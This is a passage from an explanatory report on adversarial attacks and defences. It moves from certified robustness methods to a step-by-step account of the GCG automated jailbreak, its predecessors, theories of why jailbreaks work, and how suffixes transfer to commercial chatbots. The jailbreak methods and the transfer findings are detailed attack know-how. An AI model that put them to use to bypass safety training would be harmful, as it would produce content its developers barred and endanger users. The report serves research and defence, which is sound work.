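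Their method applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero: z = max(0, ẑ). If an attacker may change each input value by up to ε, the network's final scores can fall anywhere in some set. For a deep network this set has a complicated, non-convex shape, and searching it exactly takes far too long. Wong and Kolter enclose it in a larger, simpler shape. Suppose that for the allowed inputs, a unit's incoming value ẑ always lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive. They replace the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle

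z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

With ℓ = −1 and u = 1, for example, an incoming value of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.5. The calculation therefore gives the attacker some outputs that no real input could cause. The triangle also makes every remaining condition linear, so finding the smallest possible lead of the correct label over a rival becomes a linear program, a well-understood type of problem. If the lead stays positive against every rival, no attack within the budget can change the answer. If it doesn't, the method can't certify the image, which may still be safe.

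Solving a separate linear program for each image and each rival label would still take too long. Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives a lower limit on the lead. Wong and Kolter showed how to calculate such a solution with one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. The same formula gives the limits ℓ and u, layer by layer. Because the whole calculation has a gradient, they could also train the network to improve its certificates.

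That training was essential, because for ordinarily trained networks the bound on the error rate was 100% in three of the four tasks Wong and Kolter tried, which guarantees nothing. After robust training on handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the error rate was guaranteed not to exceed 5.82%. Attacks using projected gradient descent produced an error rate of 4.11%, so the true worst case is between the two. But training a small network took about five hours on one processor and required a hundred to a thousand times the usual computation. Computing the bounds takes a pass for every input value, which Wong and Kolter called completely infeasible for ImageNet-sized photographs.

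### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got around the problem by not analysing the network at all. Their method takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

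Here ε is the noise, not a budget. It follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has at most p_B, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change a single value by 163 of 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by about five levels each.

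With two labels, the proof is short. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. We know only that f gives the right label to 90% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is flat and perpendicular to the shift, with the wrong label on the far side. After a shift of length d, the right label's share of the cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ). This share drops to one half when d = σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, the same radius as before. A classifier with that boundary could exist, so no one can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

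Others had proposed the method and used it to certify an ImageNet classifier, but with smaller radii than the noise guarantees. Cohen and colleagues supplied the exact formula for the radius. The formula assumes nothing about the network, so the network can be any size. It does have to classify noisy pictures well, so they trained it on noisy pictures.

In practice the probabilities are estimates. Cohen and colleagues based theirs on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the provable radius is only about 3.8σ. A prediction without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

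The table gives the results of both methods. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate for the stated budget. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard network design that normally reaches about 76% accuracy on ImageNet. They certified a sample of 500 images, so their percentages could be off by about four points.

| Source | Data | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy |
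|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | Handwritten digits | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| Wong and Kolter | Small pictures of clothing | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 90.6% | 78.3% | 65.5% |
| Wong and Kolter | Human activity data | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 95.1% | 92.2% | 78.1% |
| Wong and Kolter | House numbers | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 84.0% | 79.6% | 59.3% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | about 76% | 67% | 49% |
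| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | about 76% | 57% | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | about 76% | 44% | 12% |

Raising the noise level σ on ImageNet allows larger certificates but hides more of the picture, so accuracy on unaltered photographs falls from 67% to 44% down the table.

### Cheaper adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a network is robust, and its many-step attacks made it slow. In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Leslie Rice and Kolter went back to the one-step fast gradient sign method, despite its poor record in training. They started the step from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. After six minutes of training, a CIFAR-10 network kept about 45% accuracy under projected gradient descent at 8/255, roughly the level Mądry and colleagues had reached. After 12 hours, an ImageNet network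 kept 43% at the much smaller budget of 2/255.

The method can fail suddenly if the network adapts to the one-step attack during training and loses nearly all its resistance to projected gradient descent. Wong, Rice and Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting. To address it, they ran the stronger attack on a few images during training and stopped when accuracy collapsed.

### Why hardly anyone used these defences

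In 2023 Zou and colleagues, including Kolter and Fredrikson, wrote in their jailbreak paper that the best defences against adversarial examples were "almost never used in practice", and cited randomised smoothing, Kolter's own method, as one example. They presented no survey of deployed systems, so this is expert testimony rather than a measurement, but Kolter had little reason to play down the use of his own work.

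They blamed the computation required, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, and protection against only a narrow range of attacks. Fast adversarial training had already removed much of the extra computation for developers willing to do without a proof. The loss of accuracy is harder to accept. A company whose photo classifier is right 76% of the time would have to accept 67% for all its customers, in return for a guarantee against an attack that most of them will never face.

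The most serious problem is probably that the certificates cover a narrow range of attacks, as the eyeglass frames show. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet covers a change to every pixel value of about a third of one brightness level. If frames cover 6.5% of an image of the same size, recolouring them by a tenth of the brightness range gives an ℓ2 distance of about 10. That is more than three times the largest radius in the table, and real frames change the image far more. Wong and Kolter had acknowledged in their paper that their bound did not cover the glasses or simple rotations of an image.

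The situation in 2026 looks much the same for large commercial models, judging by what *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes about models that read both images and text. Certificates are even harder to apply to text alone, because they cover only small changes to an input, and a jailbreak can change the text by any amount. Zou and colleagues thought attacks on language models might follow the same course as attacks on image classifiers, and suggested looking for alternatives to repairing models that had already learned to produce harmful content.

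## How did a Carnegie Mellon team automate the search for jailbreaks?

In July 2023 Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, working with Zifan Wang of the Center for AI Safety and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, published a program that writes jailbreaks. The program takes a request that a chatbot would refuse and searches for a short, mostly gibberish string that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. Most of the program's parts had already been published, the oldest in 2017. But a month earlier, a group that included Carlini and Nasr had reported that automatic search did not work reliably on such models.

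### Why gradient attacks struggled with text

Gradient attacks rely on a straight-line approximation that may be inaccurate for text, because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't adjust them slightly like pixels. Trying every string is impossible in practice, since a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size that Meta's Llama models used at the time, has 32,000²⁰ possibilities, or about 10⁹⁰.

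A language model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and everything after that layer is smooth enough to compute gradients. An attacker who has the weights can run gradient descent on the embeddings as if they were pixels, which Zou and colleagues found relatively trivial. But chatbot users can only type text, and the optimized embeddings usually lie between those of real tokens, so they don't correspond to any text.

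Two methods are designed to keep such a search close to real tokens. PEZ repeatedly rounds the embeddings to actual tokens and computes the gradient at those tokens. GBDA assigns a probability to every token at every position, adjusts those probabilities smoothly, and selects the most probable tokens at the end. Both did very badly on chat models.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The approach that eventually worked keeps to real tokens and uses the gradient only as a guide to which swaps are worth trying. It goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. A program can represent a token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The entries are always 0 or 1 in practice, but one can still compute how fast the loss L would change if they varied smoothly. Replacing token a with token b lowers one entry from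 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

Running the model once forward and once backward gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position. Finding the true changes would take a separate run for each swap.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. By changing at most 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than nine stories in ten. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label world news as science and technology. Attacks that swapped whole words were much harder, because a swap such as "good" for "bad" changes the meaning and makes the new label correct. With one or two swaps limited to words of similar meaning, the attack fooled a sentiment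 classifier on only 2% of the sentences the classifier had originally got right.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text alone and put extra tokens in front of it. They looked for one trigger that would work on any input:

minimise over t_adv: E_t[ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ].

Here t is an ordinary input, t_adv is the trigger, ỹ is the label the attacker wants, and E_t averages the loss over many inputs. Adding three words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding one word made it label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues traced that result to biases in the training data, from which the model had learned to associate certain words with certain answers.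 They also found a prefix that made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, write racist text whatever the user typed next.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to find out what a language model already knows. At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position in the prompt, ranks every token in the vocabulary by its estimated effect, and runs the model with each of the top k to find the best. With an automatic prompt of mostly unrelated words, RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, judged the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt.

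The last predecessor, ARCA, appeared in March 2023 in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, by Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), including Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon. The gradient at the current token may be a poor guide to a very different token, so ARCA improves the estimate by averaging the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens. It can also search for a prompt and a reply together. For example, it found French prompts that GPT-2 continued in English. But GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse anything.

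### A failed attack and a theory of jailbreaks

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models. Each attack had to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens by adding up to 30 tokens to the user's side of a harmless conversation. On Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative fine-tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA 1%.

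The attacks' failure against Vicuna was weak evidence that its training had made it robust. Even on a LLaMA chat model without any safety training, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time when its tokens came before the question, though it reached 61% when they came after. To find out whether the models were strong or the attacks weak, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on puzzles known to have a solution. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make it close the bracket instead. They ran the model on up to a million token sequences per phrase to find rare continuations like this one, along with text that produced them, and then tested whether each attack could find such text. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

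Some chat models accept pictures, which they convert into numbers of the same kind as token embeddings. Carlini and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the pixels. On all four models they tried, including some built on Vicuna, this attack produced the toxic phrase every time. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed too. The image results suggested this but did not prove it, because a picture can give the model combinations of numbers that no text produces.

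Meanwhile, people were writing jailbreaks by hand, often with elaborate role play, and sharing them online. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributed the success of these jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a user might ask the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless in itself. Based on the text the model learned from, a refusal would be very unlikely after that opening.

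The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because the initial training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training. GPT-4 had learned to read requests in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits, but its safety training did not reliably carry over to them. A more capable model can be easier to attack in this way. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear answers to 91% of such requests, apparently because it couldn't read them.

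Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests, comparing each technique with a version that lacked the part thought to make it work. Asking GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase worked on 7 requests, while asking it to begin with a greeting worked on 2. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal worked on 8, while rules that encouraged it worked on none. With so few requests, the first difference could easily be chance, but the second probably isn't. Combining techniques was far more effective, with one combination working on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3. For both models, every request succeeded with at least one of the 28 attacks compared. Claude refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request presented as role play, but was still vulnerable to the other techniques.

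Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of either model, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the explanation as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for such failures as not sufficiently understood. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) relies on it to test whether techniques that a model resists one at a time succeed when combined.

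Competing objectives suggested that an automatic attack could aim to control only the first few words of the reply. Carlini and colleagues had already used this shortcut in their experiments.

### Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

Zou and colleagues leave the user's request as it is and add a suffix of 20 tokens. They then choose a target opening for the reply, one that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. The loss measures how unlikely this opening is:

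L(x₁:ₙ) = −log p(x*ₙ₊₁:ₙ₊ₕ | x₁:ₙ).

Here x₁:ₙ is everything the model reads, including the developer's instructions, the request and the suffix, and x* is the target opening, which has H tokens. Computing the loss takes only one run of the model, because the attacker has already chosen the target and the model doesn't have to write a reply. The opening repeats the request because, if the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix could produce it with an instruction to ignore the request and do something else.

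Each step of the attack, called greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, has four parts:

1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each position of the suffix.
2. At each position, list the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries. With k = 256 and 20 positions, this gives a pool of 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw B = 512 swaps from the pool at random, and run the model on each of the resulting suffixes to find its exact loss.
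4. Adopt the suffix with the lowest loss and return to the beginning.

Ebrahimi's formula also subtracts the gradient entry for the token already in place. That entry is the same for every candidate at a given position, so leaving it out doesn't change how the candidates rank there. The algorithm adopts the best suffix in the batch even when it is worse than the current one, so the loss can go up between steps.

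A toy example, with invented numbers, shows a single step. The vocabulary has five words: apple, river, seven, green and quietly. The suffix has two positions and currently reads "apple apple". The target is a reply to a question about the weather that begins "Sure, here is the forecast". The current loss is 4.0, which means that this opening has a probability of e⁻⁴·⁰, or about 1.8%. The gradient gives these estimates of how each swap would change the loss:

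| New word | At position 1 | At position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| river | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| seven | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| green | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| quietly | +0.7 | +0.2 |

With k = 2, the pool contains "river" and "seven" for position 1, and "seven" and "green" for position 2. Suppose B = 3 and the random draw leaves out "seven" at position 1. The program runs the model on the other three suffixes and finds losses of 4.3 for "river apple", 2.5 for "apple seven" and 3.9 for "apple green". It adopts "apple seven", which raises the probability of the opening to about 8.2%.

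The swap with the best estimate, "river" at position 1, made the loss worse. An attack that used only the estimates would have chosen it, so the exact check is needed. AutoPrompt would have made the check, but only at one position. If that had been position 1, the best swap it could have found was "seven", with a loss of, say, 3.4.

AutoPrompt picks one position before comparing candidate swaps, while GCG compares candidates from all positions at once. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor but report a surprisingly large effect. A likely reason is that some positions offer no useful swap at a given step, so AutoPrompt wastes the step when it picks one of them. The settings may also have contributed, since both methods used k = 256 and 512 evaluations per step. A single position then offers only 256 different swaps, so if the reported settings are taken literally, at least half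 of AutoPrompt's evaluations were repeats.

To find one suffix that works for many requests, the program sums their losses and gradients, limiting the size of each gradient so that no request dominates. It starts with one request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set. The program can also sum losses and gradients across several models, and Zou and colleagues used this to make suffixes that transfer to commercial chatbots.

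A full run has 500 steps and evaluates 256,000 suffixes for one request. Scoring every suffix on 25 requests would take up to 6.4 million runs of the model. That is a lot of computation compared with typing a jailbreak by hand, but very little compared with testing all 10⁹⁰ possible strings. Without the gradient as a guide, even one step would take too much computation, because there are about 640,000 ways to replace one of the 20 tokens, and checking them all once would take two and a half times as many evaluations as the entire 500-step search.

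### Results on open models

To measure the attack, Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench. One half consists of 500 harmful strings, such as threats and false claims, with an average length of 16 tokens. An attack on these succeeds only if the model outputs the exact string. The other half consists of 500 harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. A version of Vicuna without safety training generated both sets, imitating examples the team had written.

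The team attacked two models with about seven billion weights each, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first two results columns show the share of 100 strings or requests for which a separate search found a text that worked. For the strings, the attack's tokens made up the whole user message. The last two columns show results for a single suffix, which the program optimised on 25 requests and the team then tried on 100 others.

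| Model | Method | Exact strings | Single requests | 25 requests, one suffix | 100 held-out requests, same suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
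| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

GCG's advantage is clearest when the model has to output an exact string, because there is only one way to do that but many ways to comply with a request. One GCG suffix also worked on 84% of the held-out requests to Llama-2, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

On requests to Vicuna, however, AutoPrompt did just as well. With an affirmative opening as its target and the new method for handling several requests, this 2020 algorithm broke the chat model almost every time. In June, ARCA, generally the stronger algorithm, had succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna. The two tests are not directly comparable, since the June test involved making the model suddenly abusive in the middle of a polite conversation rather than making it agree to a user's request. But the contrast suggests that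 the choice of target contributed at least as much to the breakthrough on Vicuna as the improved search did.

On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each one, yet a single suffix optimised over several requests worked on 84% of requests it had never been optimised for. Suitable suffixes must therefore exist for most requests, and many of the separate searches failed to find them. Optimising over several requests may steer the search away from suffixes that fit only one wording.

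Some of the suffixes were partly readable. One contained a garbled but recognisable instruction to put the word "Sure" into the reply. The program started from an arbitrary string and had no model of human persuasion, but it produced something like the trick people were already using by hand. Zou and colleagues note that in attacks on images, by contrast, the altered pixels usually mean nothing to a person.

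Zou and colleagues suggest that no one had done this before, although the techniques were familiar, because researchers were still thinking about text classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to preserve the meaning of the original text, so adding a string of junk proves little, but a chatbot should refuse a forbidden request whatever string is attached. The team adds that language models had only recently become capable enough to make forbidden answers worth extracting.

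### What the success rates leave out

Deciding whether a model has complied is a weak point. Zou and colleagues say that this may involve human judgement. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows their procedure, describes a simpler rule: an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of about 30 words and phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". This rule can count an attack as successful when the model produces nonsense, changes the subject or gives useless instructions. It can also count a successful attack as a refusal, because the list includes "illegal" and a reply may give full instructions while remarking that they are illegal. The first kind of mistake is probably more common with gibberish suffixes, which can confuse a model as well as make it comply. Later benchmarks, such as HarmBench, were designed to make the judging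 more consistent.

The exact-string results avoid this problem because a program can check them without interpreting anything. That makes 88% and 57% the most reliable numbers in the table, though the task is artificial. Making a model repeat a threatening sentence shows that a user can control its output, but it gives the user no new information.

The fixed opening causes a different kind of error because the search minimises the loss on that opening, which is only a stand-in for a harmful answer. A model may begin with "Sure" and then refuse, as Carlini and colleagues saw when Vicuna produced the insult they wanted and immediately added that it was joking. A model might also answer the request but be unlikely to use that exact phrase. The search then tries to force an unnatural wording, and may discard a suffix that would have worked. The attack success rate can therefore overstate the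 harm in the replies and understate how easily an attacker could get the model to comply.

The held-out requests are also a fairly mild test of universality. They come from the same generator as the 25 training requests and cover the same themes, so the results show that a suffix carries over to similar requests but are weaker evidence about very different ones. Each result in that column comes from one suffix, and another run of the search might yield a better or worse one. With 100 requests, chance alone could also move the 84% by about seven points either way.

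Repeated sampling of Llama 2 by Chouldechova and colleagues suggests that some requests in any such test may succeed without a suffix if repeated enough times.

### What later gradient methods changed

Zou and colleagues expected that others could improve their method, for example by combining ARCA's averaged gradients with a search over all positions. Later researchers have generally kept the loop of estimating, sampling and checking while improving its parts.

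Much of that work reduces the computation the search requires. Some versions use a small model to discard poor candidates before the target model scores the rest. Others carry over gradient information from previous steps, so that one misleading estimate has less effect, and still others replace several tokens at once. Another approach trains a language model on successful suffixes from many searches so that it can write new ones, which moves most of the computation to a single training run.

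Other researchers changed the target from one fixed phrase for every model to an opening that the particular model would naturally use when it complies. An attack can also generate whole replies and reward those that a judge rates as harmful. Scoring whole replies comes closer to measuring what an attacker wants, but it makes each evaluation slower and lets the search exploit the judge's mistakes.

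A third change makes the suffix read more like ordinary language. Filters can easily spot random-looking tokens because a language model assigns them a very low probability, so some later methods add a penalty for improbable text to the loss. This makes the search harder. All of these methods still take their gradients from a model whose weights the attacker can read, and the companies behind the leading commercial chatbots keep their models' weights secret.

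## Why did attacks built on open models work on commercial chatbots?

Because the weights of commercial models were secret, Zou and colleagues built suffixes using only open models. They then added these suffixes to requests to closed models, where they often worked.

### The transfer test of 2023

The team ran the search twice on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna, and once on those models together with two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each run used 25 requests and produced one suffix. The team then tried the three suffixes, separately and joined into one, on 388 other requests.

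| Model | Request alone | Request plus "Sure, here's" | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Joined suffix | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
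| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

The last column is the "ensemble" result, which counts a request as broken if at least one of the four suffixes works on it. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. No single suffix worked on more than about a third of the requests to GPT-4. The joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 than the short ones because the model often failed to parse the input and returned a request for clarification.

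The figure for Google's PaLM-2 isn't comparable with the rest because the team drew eight replies from it for each prompt and counted a success if any complied. The ensemble therefore had up to 32 chances per request, compared with four on the other models.

Claude 2 complied with only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some requests before the model saw them. They manually got at least one forbidden answer from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that replaced the key terms. One team member reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work. An attacker who does a little editing can therefore succeed more often than the automatic attacks did.

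### Disclosure and publication

Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. They wrote that the examples printed in the paper would probably stop working as a result, but doubted that the companies could fix the underlying weakness. The team published the method and the code anyway. They argued that any determined group could find such a simple technique, and that handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so the added harm was small for the time being.

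Disclosure also made the result harder to check, because a company can block known suffixes or add a filter without telling anyone. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) gives this as a reason for drawing its conclusions from open models. If a suffix fails on GPT-4 after July 2023, the model may have become more robust, or OpenAI may only have patched it against that kind of text.

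### Resemblance between models

Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack worked best on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, making Vicuna a rough copy of ChatGPT. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer well between a model and its distilled copy. If their explanation is right, the attack's low success rate on Claude 2 may be weak evidence of good safety training, because Claude 2 may just resemble Vicuna less.

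The team proposed testing the idea on distilled copies of other chatbots and ran a partial test. Suffixes built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate against a group of closed models than suffixes built on other models. But the average covers several targets, so it doesn't show that the gain came from attacks on Claude. A resemblance to ChatGPT also doesn't explain the result for Claude 1, where adding the Guanaco models raised the success rate from 2.6% to 37.6%.

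A more direct test came from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They gave 20 open models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and noted, for each prompt, which 100 others lay nearest to it in a model's internal representation. If G and G′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, the similarity of the models is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

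the number of pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. They then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. Whenever two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs showed the same pattern, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

Next, they deliberately made models more similar. In each of three pairs, they trained one model, the student, on the answers that the other, the teacher, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. This training raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, as did suffixes built on the student with greedy coordinate gradient.

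This is good evidence for the Vicuna explanation, because the students had never seen how their teachers answered a harmful request. An attacker could collect the same kind of harmless answers from a commercial chatbot without arousing suspicion. But all the teachers were open models. The main comparison is also between each student before and after training, so some of the gain might come from the extra training itself rather than the choice of teacher.

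It is less clear why similar models should share weaknesses. Zou and colleagues pointed to the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues had found in image classifiers. Networks trained on similar data tend to share these features. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offered a related hypothesis for text. It found that a gibberish trigger lies close to the text it was built to elicit in a model's internal representation, and suggested that the model may therefore process the trigger as if it were meaningful. The paper called transfer an open problem.

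### The first few words and the refusal direction

Two other explanations concern how models refuse. One draws on a 2024 paper in which Qi and colleagues argued that safety training is only "a few tokens deep", affecting mainly how a reply begins. Angell and colleagues cite it for the observation that an attacker can get past safety training by writing the first words of the model's reply. If many models share this weakness, an attack that controls the opening will work on all of them. That helps explain why "Sure, here is" was such a good target, but not why the same gibberish produces that opening in different models. Plainly asking for the opening did much less, raising GPT-4's rate only from 8.0% to 13.1%.

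The other explanation starts from a finding that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024. As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. Take the average activation a over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

v = mean(a for harmful prompts) − mean(a for harmless prompts).

The result v is the refusal direction. Subtracting it from the activations makes a model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. A suffix might work by pushing the activations away from this direction.

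Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this on four open models. The group included Kolter and others from Carnegie Mellon. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't built for. For each combination they measured the push,

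a(request)·v − a(request + suffix)·v,

which is how far the suffix moves the activations back along v.

Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often in all four models. With the other factors at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 for Qwen 2.5 and about 3 for Llama 3.2. The push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity between the new request and the one the suffix was built for made little difference.

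The correlation is not very surprising, because v was constructed to separate prompts that a model refuses from those it answers, and a suffix that stops a refusal should move the activations accordingly. Ball and colleagues therefore also changed the search to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the share of successful combinations from 1.4% to 2.1%, while the two strongest settings made the attack worse. The push probably contributes to success, but rewarding it in the search helps only a little.

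Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is hard to jailbreak, worked fairly well on the more vulnerable Qwen, and the push again predicted which ones worked. Suffixes built on Qwen succeeded on Llama too rarely to analyse. The refusal direction plausibly explains what a working suffix does inside a model, but resemblance between models is still the better explanation of why a suffix found on one can work on another.

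### Weaker transfer in later tests

Transfer appeared fragile in the 2023 experiments. In the run on four models, the suffix's success rate on closed models rose for roughly the first half of the search and then fell, even though the suffix kept improving slightly on the open models. The later steps were apparently fitting the suffix to quirks of those particular models. An attacker who can't test on the target has no obvious way to know when to stop.

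In September 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reported that suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco worked 70% of the time on Falcon, a third open model, but only 12% of the time on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM.

Meade and colleagues then tested transfer to 13 open models. They rebuilt suffixes on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the plain request. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had safety training based on preferences between replies. On all six, the average gain was close to zero, even though the test used the same requests used to build the suffixes. The other seven had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, and several were easy to break.

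Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) also repeated part of the original experiment and got similar results on four models, which they took to mean that the 2023 figures were sound but covered too few models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had built the suffixes on three of those four models, so only the MPT result tested transfer. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that the triggers "are not universal", but in the published version they claimed only that the triggers do not transfer consistently.

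Preference training can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI had used it on the GPT models that the 2023 suffixes broke. Vicuna's resemblance to ChatGPT would explain why the suffixes worked on those models anyway. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Its suffixes, apparently built on Llama 2, worked on 15.5% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 17.0% on GPT-4, about half the success rate of a single Vicuna suffix in 2023. However, OpenAI's changes to the models in the meantime could also explain the lower rates.

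### Filters for improbable text

A filter can catch random-looking suffixes by their perplexity, which is low for text that a language model finds predictable. For a text of n tokens, the log perplexity is

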